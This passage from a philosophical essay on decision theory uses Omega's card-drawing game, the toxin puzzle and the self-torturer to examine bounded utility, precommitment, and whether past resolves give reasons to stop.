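Any loss from delay would break the tie. If pressing the button on day n is worth 0.99ⁿ, pressing today, on day 0, is worth 1 and waiting until tomorrow is worth at most 0.99. If delay brings a small benefit instead, the button poses the same problem as an ever-better wine, because waiting one more day always looks better.

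Arntzenius and colleagues describe a related case in which correct prediction doesn't help. Fred has to say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions, and he wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so if he expects to say "0" forever, he gains nothing by changing one answer. Always saying "0" is therefore self-consistent. They think Fred is irrational if he could have formed an intention at the start that made him likely to win, but didn't. If he couldn't, they find no fault with any of his choices.

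### Putting a limit on utility

A bounded utility function gives the card player a best stopping point. Suppose utility equals V up to 1,000 and then stays at 1,000. After nine stars the player has 512, and drawing another card has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so the player draws. After ten stars utility is already at its maximum of 1,000, so the player stops.

A ceiling has a different effect if Omega promises to double the function that guides choice, because at some point Omega has no prize big enough to offer. Wei Dai could not imagine a prize worth a 99.9% chance of death, and so guessed that this would happen before the eleventh card. Yudkowsky suggested that Omega could heal everyone else in reality and let them live and grow forever. He would gladly accept a 99.9% chance of dying for a 0.1% chance of that. Wei Dai would not, but would accept a 60% chance of death for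 the same prize.

A ceiling on utility also limits how much risk a player will accept over a whole series of offers. If death is worth 0, the player accepts an offer only if it raises utility by a large enough factor to make up for the lower chance of survival. If the player starts at utility q and the ceiling is M, utility can rise by a factor of at most M/q, so the chance of survival can't fall below q/M times its starting value, however Omega divides up the offers. In the Lifespan Dilemma, someone whose original lifespan is worth half the maximum would never let an 80% chance of survival fall below 40%.

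That protection is weak if the ceiling is very high. With a ceiling of 10³⁰, the player takes 100 cards, as in the game with 100 offers. But the function makes a player who is close to the ceiling extremely timid. At 999.5 out of 1,000, they would refuse a one-in-a-thousand risk of death no matter how large the prize.

Arntzenius and colleagues also object that unbounded preferences can be coherent. Their example is Methuselah, who would give up a dollar for any chance, however small, of a longer life, if the extra life were long enough. No bounded utility function fits his preferences, yet they have no obvious flaw.

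Philosophers have developed a stronger argument for a bound in recent work on unbounded utility, and it doesn't require an endless series of decisions. Suppose the card player rolls a die after every star and leaves on a one or a two. This plan gives a 75% chance of survival. Its expected utility is 0.6 + 0.72 + 0.864 and so on, with each term 1.2 times the last, so it is infinite. The plan seems better than any plan to stop after a fixed number of cards, and it is much safer than most of them. But the player won't want to follow it, because when they roll a one or a two, they have a finite prize and could start the plan again with an infinite expectation.

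Suppose two players, Ann and Ben, each follow the die plan with their own deck. Whatever Ann ends up with will be finite, and so worse than Ben's game, which has infinite expected utility. Ben's game therefore seems better than Ann's. But the same argument shows that Ann's is better than Ben's, and the two games are exactly alike before they start. Anyone who accepts unbounded utilities and gambles like these must therefore reject the natural principle that one gamble is better than another if it is better than every possible result of the other. A bounded function avoids this conflict because every gamble then has a finite expected utility, and at least one of its possible results is at least that good.

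Arntzenius and colleagues would reject the principle. They consider a similar pair of lottery tickets, A and B. Whatever A turns out to be worth, its owner should expect B to be worth more, and vice versa. Bill Gates pays a cent to swap A for B and another cent to swap back. In their view this doesn't show that his preferences are irrational, because approving of each bet in an infinite collection doesn't commit anyone to approving of the whole collection.

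This is a consistent position, but it makes utility functions harder to use. If a player thinks there is even a one in a billion chance of meeting Omega and following the die plan, every option that leaves this chance open has infinite expected utility. The player can no longer use expected utility to choose between eating breakfast and playing Russian roulette, as long as both leave that chance open. Someone who wants a utility function for making decisions has good reason to prefer a bounded one, or at least one that grows slowly enough to keep such expectations finite.

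### Deadlines, satisficing and binding

A deadline changes the game rather than the utility function. As we have seen, a player who faces a fixed last offer takes every card, so the chance of surviving depends entirely on when Omega chooses to stop. A random deadline can be less dangerous. Suppose that after each star, Omega packs up the deck with probability 1/2 and lets the player keep the prize. Drawing whenever possible then has nine times the expected utility of stopping now, and the player has an 82% chance of surviving. But if the probability of packing up is 4/9 or less, the expected utility is infinite again.

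Nesov instead proposed limiting the player's plans. If the player must choose a program that fits in a computer's initial memory, there are finitely many plans and one of them is best. The best plan would be a program that draws for as long as any program of that size can before stopping. Computer scientists call such programs busy beavers, and even a short one can run for longer than the age of the universe. A player who followed this plan would have almost no chance of surviving.

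Satisficing means settling for an option that is good enough, even if a better one is available. It works for the ever-better wine, whose value never exceeds 10. The owner can wait 99 days and know she has missed at most 0.1. The card player has no such guarantee, because every stopping point falls infinitely short of what is available. For unbounded cases like this, Arntzenius and colleagues would rank the choices, with two years of extra life better than one, without calling any number the right one to ask for.

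A card player could still set a target. They would take two cards to keep at least an 80% chance of survival, or ten to leave with a life worth at least 1,000. Either target needs a justification beyond expected V, because a player who maximises expected V will want to take another card. If the player cares about nothing beyond a life worth 1,000, V was the wrong utility function and a bounded one would describe them better.

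Binding is another name for precommitment. If the player could have Omega take the deck away after ten stars, the plan would be worth the full 357. Eve could likewise commit herself to taking a million pieces of apple. Neither has a best commitment, because one more star or piece would always be better, but both can avoid disaster.

The binding has to be very strong. Arntzenius and colleagues credit James Dreier with the observation that if Eve has even a one in ten million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others, she will take infinitely many of them with probability 1. In the card game, suppose Omega repeats the offer every second and a player who has decided to stop has a one in a million chance, each time, of giving in. On average, the player will draw a card about every 12 days and die in about four months. To be safe, the player needs the offers to end, or the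 chance of giving in to shrink quickly enough.

Arntzenius and his coauthors hold that an agent who is ruined only because it can't bind itself is unlucky, not irrational. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) replies that this defence has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and that we should reject it. The defence does seem to excuse too much. The stamp collector who kept paying pennies to trade in a circle could also have saved her money by binding herself not to trade, but most people would still blame her preferences for the loss.

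The card player has a better excuse than the collector, because every plan available to the player either kills them or is one they will want to abandon. This excuse applies only if the player's utility function makes each further card worth the risk. Conchis's player doesn't have it, because they can leave after nine stars without binding themselves to do so.

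## Whether having decided to stop is a reason to stop

A card player who can't bind themselves can still decide in advance when to stop. Suppose the player decided before the game to draw one card and then leave. The card was a star, so stopping is now worth 2. Omega offers another card from the same deck, and drawing it is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The player remembers the earlier decision, but nothing enforces it.

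The figures of 2 and 3.6 would have been the same without any resolve to stop. The resolve can count in favour of stopping only if it adds something to one side of the comparison.

### The bootstrapping objection

In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that deciding to do something doesn't by itself give a person a reason to do it. If it did, people could create a reason to do anything just by deciding to do it, a problem known as bootstrapping. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, takes the same view. Adopting an aim doesn't give a person a reason to pursue it, since the aim may be pointless or harmful.

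Suppose the player resolved to stop because they thought a second star would raise the value of their life only from 2 to 2.2. They therefore valued a second draw at 1.98, slightly less than stopping. Omega now points out that the star would raise the value to 4. It would be odd if a decision based on a mistake still gave the player some reason to stop.

A defender of resolves can reply that discovering the mistake cancels the reason. Piller (2013), in *The Bootstrapping Objection*, rejects every version of Broome's argument and begins with a similar point about beliefs. A philosopher who believes, against all the evidence, that he is better than average may infer that his luck will change. The inference is good, but the conclusion is unreasonable because it rests on an unreasonable belief. Similarly, a badly made resolve might give no reason to act even if a well-made one does. The bootstrapping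 objection is therefore stronger against the claim that every decision creates a reason than against the claim that some do.

Broome also has to explain why intentions seem to make demands on us. A player who intends to stop, and believes that stopping requires leaving the table, is irrational if they don't intend to leave. Broome answers that rationality forbids this combination, which the player can avoid by intending to leave or by giving up the intention to stop. A reason to do one of two things need not be a reason to do each of them. For example, someone with a reason to make the kitchen quiet could turn off the radio or smash it, but may have no reason to smash it. So the player mustn't reach for the card while still intending to stop, but they are free to change their mind and then reach for it.

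On an intermediate view, which Brunero's *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection* attributes to Thomas Scanlon and Ruth Chang, an intention makes a difference only when a person has sufficient reason for each of several options and conclusive reason for none. Brunero also argues against this view. The view would help the agent who may press a button on any day and never does, because a resolve to press on Tuesday would distinguish Tuesday from the other days. It wouldn't help the card player, whose options, at 3.6 and 2, are not tied.

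### Hedden's present-state view

The philosopher Brian Hedden gives a more general argument against resolves in *Time-Slice Rationality*. He calls a person at one moment a "time-slice" and argues that, as far as rationality is concerned, two time-slices of one person stand in much the same relation as two different people. On his view, the past, including someone's earlier attitudes, affects what attitudes they ought to have now only through its effects on their present state of mind.

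Hedden compares a physicist who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day, without new evidence, with a conference of physicists who disagree. Only the lone physicist looks irrational, and Hedden thinks this is only because the physicists at the conference have different evidence from one another. He also appeals to cases in which it is unclear who is who. If a machine destroys a woman in New York and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco, we can work out what each copy should believe from that copy's evidence, without deciding whether either is the original woman.

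In a similar case, one card player resolved to stop after one star. A second did not, but falsely remembers doing so and is otherwise in exactly the same state of mind. It is hard to believe that one should stop and the other should draw. If they should do the same thing, having resolved to stop makes no difference to what they should do, though remembering it might.

In *Reasons without Humans*, Lenman (2017) describes how Hedden extends the view to action. A Russian nobleman gives money to liberal causes when young and to conservative causes when old. The gifts cancel out, so he might as well have kept the money. Hedden replies that standards of rationality apply to each decision and not to the sequence. He compares having stable intentions to having a good memory. Both are desirable, but a person who lacks them is unfortunate rather than irrational.

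Lenman objects that this leaves out most of what we normally call rationality. He imagines Professor Lucky, who forms all her beliefs and makes all her decisions at random and, by enormous coincidence, always gets them right. She meets Hedden's requirements at every moment, but nobody would call her rational. Lenman adds that the aims of practical reasoning often extend over time. A review of *Reasons without Persons*, the book in which Hedden develops his view, gives the example of a student who can finish a degree only by choosing a subject and sticking with it.

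Other critics look for particular requirements that hold over time. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that there is at least one, the requirement to fill in the details of one's partial plans. A player who has resolved to stop "fairly soon" would then have to settle on a number at some point. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, a reply to a different critic, Hedden accepts that there may be requirements on processes such as reasoning, but treats them as derived from more basic requirements on a person's state at a single time.

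Hedden's view lets a utility function over histories take broken resolves into account, because the player's present preferences can be about the past. If the player now cares whether their history contains a broken resolve, that preference is part of their present state of mind, and Hedden's two principles allow it to affect the choice. The view only denies that a resolve has authority over someone who no longer cares about it.

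### The case for keeping resolves

Edward McClennen and David Gauthier defended giving past decisions that kind of authority. People who can be relied on to carry out their plans have opportunities that others lack, and they thought this could make it rational to carry out the plans.

Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, quotes Gauthier's test from a 1994 article. By this test, it is rational to make a commitment, and afterwards to consider only actions that fit it, if you expect your life to go better this way than it would have gone without a commitment. Mintoff applies the test to an agreement to mow somebody's lawn. Suppose a neighbour will mend your fence today if you sincerely agree to mow her lawn next week. Having the fence mended is worth 10 to you, and mowing would make you worse off by 3. Next week the fence will already be mended, so breaking the agreement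 would leave you with 10 and keeping it with 7. But 7 is still better than the 0 you would have had without an agreement, so by Gauthier's test it is rational to mow.

Whether the card player's stopping passes the test depends on what would have happened without the resolve. If the player would have kept drawing until dead, the alternative was worth 0, so stopping with 2 passes the test. Stopping also passes if the player would never have sat down, which was worth 1. It fails if the player would have stopped after ten stars anyway, because that course was worth 357 at the start. The test also doesn't determine which resolve to make, since resolves to stop after one star, ten stars or fifty all pass when compared with drawing until dead.

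A plan that is best as a whole can also include a step that isn't the best one available. In an example from Schwarz, a person can go through a left door to a box containing $7, or through a right door to a room where they can take either a black box or a white box. A psychologist has worked out which box the person would take in that room, and has put $10 in it and nothing in the other. The person has no idea which box she predicted, so a plan to go right and take the black box is worth an expected $5, and so is a plan to go right and take the white one. The best plan is therefore to go left. But when choosing a door, the person can reason that if they went right, they would take the box the psychologist predicted and get $10, so going right is a better step than going left.

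Richard Holton defends resolutions without requiring anyone to act against their present judgement. He treats a resolution as an intention formed partly to withstand desires that a person expects to have later. Temptation often changes what people judge to be best as well as what they want, so someone who reconsiders a resolution while tempted will probably judge badly. A habit of not reconsidering at such times can therefore be rational, even if the resolution is not itself a reason.

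This suits a player who gets carried away after a star, but it suits a clear-headed player less well, because their judgement hasn't changed. A smoker who resolved to quit can say that their earlier, calmer self preferred quitting to one more cigarette. But the card player's calmer self already preferred a second card, since before the game a plan to draw two cards was worth 3.24 and a plan to draw one was worth 1.8. The only point in favour of the resolve is that stopping somewhere is better than never stopping.

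Bratman, who rejected bootstrapping, later gave a different reason to keep some resolves, which is that abandoning a plan is irrational if one can foresee regretting it. This test is hard to apply to the card game, because players who take the second card and survive have a better life than before and are glad they took it, while those who die cannot regret it. A player may dread the moment of seeing the skull, but that moment is short, and the utility of the history already includes it.

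### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes an eccentric billionaire who offers to pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, a brain scanner shows that you intend to drink a certain toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. If you pass the scan, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you are then free to change your mind about drinking. The contract forbids you to arrange any outside incentive to drink, such as a bet or a hired killer, or to have a hypnotist implant the intention.

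Suppose you would pay $5,000 to avoid the day of illness.

| What you do in the afternoon | If you had the intention at midnight | If you didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | $995,000 | −$5,000 |
| Don't drink | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Whatever happened at midnight, you are $5,000 better off if you don't drink. You can see this in advance, so you expect not to drink, and it is hard to intend something you are confident you won't do. Kavka concludes that intentions depend on reasons for acting, and that you can't intend something at will any more than you can believe it at will. The prize gives you a reason to intend to drink, but no reason to drink. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide, though not universal, agreement that an ordinary rational person couldn't form the intention just by deciding to.

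Gauthier's test favours drinking, because $995,000 is better than nothing, which is what you would have had without the commitment. If you accept the test, you can foresee drinking, so you can form the intention and collect the money. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both Gauthier's and McClennen's responses, which connect the rationality of forming an intention to the rationality of acting on it. Bratman's test favours not drinking, because with a million dollars and no illness you would have nothing to regret.

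The person at midnight is the one who benefits from accepting Gauthier's test. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni draws the same distinction between earlier and later selves for a related policy, updatelessness, which means acting on the plan one would have chosen before learning one's present situation. An earlier self may have good reason to make a later self believe in the policy, even if it is wrong from the later self's point of view. DiGiovanni also warns that people may mistake an intention for a real commitment.

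The card game has the same order of events. A player who can be trusted to stop after one star has an advantage before the game, because the first card is worth 1.8 to them and 0 to a player who would never stop. Once the star is on the table, they have already received that advantage, and stopping can't earn it again.

Kavka mentions one kind of person who could get the money honestly: someone who promises themselves they will drink and takes pride in never releasing themselves from such promises. The philosopher Richard Chappell suggests this as a solution, with the promise serving as an internal incentive. Suppose a woman would mind breaking her promise as much as losing $20,000. Drinking is then worth $995,000 to her and not drinking $980,000, so she will drink. She knows this at midnight and can therefore form the intention. This works only if she already cares about such promises, because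 someone who doesn't could make the promise at midnight and release themselves from it the next morning.

### The self-torturer

In the toxin puzzle, keeping the resolve means doing something unpleasant for no further benefit. Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994) describes a case in which abandoning every resolve leaves a man worse off than when he started. He agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never move down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each week he has a good reason to move up. If he always does, after about 19 years he will have $10 million and be in so much pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0.

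Suppose he can feel a difference only between settings at least 50 apart and would pay $20 × n² to get rid of the pain at setting n.

| Setting | Money received | Cost of the pain, compared with 0 | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 million | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |
| 250 | $2.5 million | $1.25 million | $1.25 million |
| 300 | $3 million | $1.8 million | $1.2 million |
| 500 | $5 million | $5 million | $0 |
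| 1,000 | $10 million | $20 million | −$10 million |

He prefers each setting to the one below it, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. His preferences therefore form a cycle, and no assignment of numbers to the settings can represent them. The card player's preferences don't form a cycle, but there is an endless series of plans, each better than the one before.

*The Problem of Self-Torture* (White 2015) examines the usual solution, that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point and keep to it. Quinn held that a reasonable plan still binds if the man correctly foresaw all the relevant facts, including what he would later prefer. Bratman's regret test gives the same result, since a man who abandons the plan can expect to keep going and regret it. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman raise a difficulty for such answers. It isn't obvious what a woman has done wrong if she plans to stop at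 25, changes her mind when she gets there, and stops at 26, which she prefers.

White has a more damaging objection, which concerns a man who makes no plan, vaguely expects to stop in time, and ends up at 1,000. He has plainly made a mistake without breaking any resolve, so the mistake can't consist in breaking one. Another man with no plan who stops at a sensible point avoids that mistake, though he had no resolve to keep.

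Tenenbaum and Raffman's own explanation is that the man has the vague project of living a fairly comfortable life. He doesn't have to refuse the money at any particular step to achieve this, but he has to refuse at some point. If he never does, his conduct as a whole is irrational even if no single step is. White replies that this doesn't settle when he may turn down a better option for the sake of such a project. Somebody writing an article near a leaking nuclear plant has to write at some point, but that hardly makes it reasonable to stay and write now instead of going home to write.

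White proposes that the man may move up only if the move could have been part of a plan that was reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not he adopted one. To find such a plan, White uses a method from Erik Carlson. The man compares settings far enough apart for him to have clear preferences between them, and plans to stop at the highest one that he prefers to every lower one. If he compares settings in steps of 50, this is 250. He should stop there even if he never resolved to. If someone had offered him a single choice between 250 and 251, he could have taken 251, because he would not have had 0 and the other lower settings as alternatives.

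White's proposal explains the self-torturer's mistake better than an appeal to his resolve does, but it doesn't help the player with an endless deck. That player has no best place to stop, so Carlson's method never picks out a last card. If there are exactly 100 offers, the method picks the hundredth.

### A penalty for breaking the resolve

If the player cares about keeping resolves, the utility function can include this. Suppose breaking the resolve reduces a history's utility by K units, once, however many cards the player takes afterwards. The resolve was to stop after one star, and the player now has two.

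With one more card available, drawing it has an expected utility of 3.6 − K, so the player keeps the resolve if K is more than 1.6. With two more, drawing both has an expected utility of 0.81 × 8 = 6.48 before subtracting the penalty K, so K must be more than 4.48 for the player to keep the resolve. With n more, K must be more than 2 × 1.8ⁿ − 2.

| Further cards on offer | Value of taking them all, before the penalty | K needed to keep the player to the resolve |
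|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6.48 | 4.48 |
| 10 | 714 | 712 |
| 100 | about 6.7 × 10²⁵ | about 6.7 × 10²⁵ |

In these figures, the penalty also applies to players who die, since they broke the resolve by taking the card. If it applies only to survivors, two further cards are worth 0.81 × (8 − K), and K has to be more than about 5.53.

If the offers never end, no finite K is enough. Even if K is a million, a plan to take 23 more cards is worth about 1.49 million before the penalty, so it is better than stopping. The penalty applies only once, so a player who breaks the resolve for this reason is then back in the original game, with a higher stopping value and nothing to hold them to the new plan.

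A penalty that grows with the prizes would work. Suppose the player loses 0.8 times the current stopping value for each card they take after the point where they resolved to stop. The penalty is then 1.6 for the second card and 3.2 for the third. Taking both is worth 6.48 − 1.6 − 0.9 × 3.2 = 2, exactly the same as stopping, and the same is true of any finite number of cards. With a fraction slightly above 0.8, stopping is strictly better. But someone with this attitude minds breaking a resolve more and more as the prizes grow, without limit. Few people are like that, and the penalty in effect cancels most of what Omega offers.

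The self-torturer needs only a moderate penalty. Suppose he has resolved to stop at 250. He could go up to 299 without feeling any difference and receive another $490,000, but at 300 the extra pain would outweigh the extra money. A penalty worth a little more than $490,000 to him would be enough to keep him at 250.

A finite K is also enough in the card game if the utility function is bounded. With the earlier ceiling of 1,000, the best the player can do by breaking the resolve is to take nine more cards, which is worth 0.9⁹ × 1,000, or about 387, so any K above about 385 is enough to keep them from doing so. With conchis's logarithmic function, a K of about 1.59 is enough, because the best alternative is to take eight more cards for an expected utility of 2.69, and stopping gives 1.10. In both cases, the penalty can make the player stop earlier, but they would stop at some point without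 it.

The player might instead rank every history in which they keep the resolve above every history in which they break it. They would then stop after one star, however many cards Omega offered. This ranking violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, because no prize could make up for even the smallest chance of breaking the resolve. The player now needs two numbers per history instead of one, the first for whether they kept the resolve and the second for everything else, and compares histories by the second only when they tie on the first.

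Such a player would turn down a second card from a deck that contained only stars. They would also give up any amount of V to reduce the chance of a lapse from one in a billion to one in two billion. A large finite penalty gives more sensible results. If utility is limited to 1,000 and K is 1,000, the player would never deliberately break the resolve after the first star, but they would accept a 1% risk of breaking it by accident for anything worth more than 10.

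### What belongs in the utility function

People who keep their resolves can have quite different reasons for doing so, and not all of the reasons call for a penalty.

Some people value keeping a resolve for its own sake. They would be sorry to have broken one even if nobody found out and it had no further consequences. The penalty K is meant to represent this preference, and the utility function can apply it only if a history includes both the resolve and the later choice.

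Others value keeping resolves for its effects. It may lead people to trust them, strengthen their self-control, or save them from having to think the same question through again. These effects are already part of the histories, so they need no extra term. Suppose the player is also trying to give up smoking, which would add 5 to the utility of their life. They have a 60% chance of succeeding if they leave the card table now, but only 30% if they break their resolve to leave. Leaving is worth 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 5. Taking one last card is worth 0.9 × (4 + 0.3 × 5) = 4.95, so the player should leave. If breaking the resolve had no effect on their smoking, the card would be worth 0.9 × (4 + 3) = 6.3 and they should take it. The lower chance of quitting already accounts for the damage to their self-control, so adding a penalty for it would count it twice.

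A third kind of player stops because they resolved to. They don't value having kept the resolve or expect to benefit from keeping it. This is pure resolute choice, a rule for choosing that sometimes departs from maximising expected utility. If we add a K to make stopping the best choice, we describe the player as caring about something they don't care about.

A player's choice at the table doesn't reveal which kind of player they are, but their hopes might. Suppose the player wakes up after the game with no memory of it. They learn that they survived and that they either kept the resolve and have 2, or broke it, drew one more star and have 4. A player with a K of 5 hopes that they kept it, because the other history is worth 4 − 5 = −1. The purely resolute player hopes that they broke it, though they would not have done so on purpose.

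Only the first two kinds of value belong in the utility function. Pure resoluteness belongs in an account of how the agent chooses.

### Whether the penalty can justify any conduct

One could object that a term like K can justify anything. A gambler who has lost their savings could say they had resolved to keep playing and value keeping their resolutions. Any course of behaviour fits some utility function, such as one that rewards following that very policy, and K may look like a respectable version of the same trick.

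K is more restrictive than that function if the player has to use the same K in every game. With a K of 2, the player keeps a resolve to stop after one star when one more card is on offer, but breaks it when there are two. They would also break a resolve to stop after ten stars for a single further card, because drawing it would raise their expected utility from 1,024 to about 1,843. A utility function with a fixed K therefore can't describe someone who keeps big resolves and breaks small ones.

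Dreier's objection to charitable redescriptions applies here too, since a person who mentions their resolutions only when they want an excuse doesn't really have the preference. If the gambler is sincere, the utility function explains why they kept playing but doesn't show that their preference is good.

There is even a desire that no choice can satisfy. Schwarz imagines an agent whose only basic desire is to avoid maximising expected utility, and who knows this for certain. He argues that all their options then have the same expected utility, so whatever they choose, they maximise it.

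A more practical difficulty is that a penalty strong enough to protect good resolves also protects bad ones. Suppose the player resolved to take two cards, drew a star, and then learned that 90% of the remaining cards are skulls. The second card is now worth 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and stopping is worth 2 − K because it breaks the resolve. If K is more than 1.6, the player takes a card that will probably kill them. K must also be more than 1.6 for a player who resolved to take one card from the original deck to turn down a second.

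The player can avoid this by being more exact about what they value. Most people who admire keeping a resolve don't admire sticking to one after learning that it was based on a mistake. The penalty could apply only when the player breaks a resolve without learning anything important since making it, which is close to Quinn's condition for a plan that still binds. The history would have to record what the player knew when they made the resolve and what they learned afterwards. With this change, a player with a K of 2 refuses the card from the deck full of skulls, and still keeps a resolve to stop after one star if only one more card is on offer.
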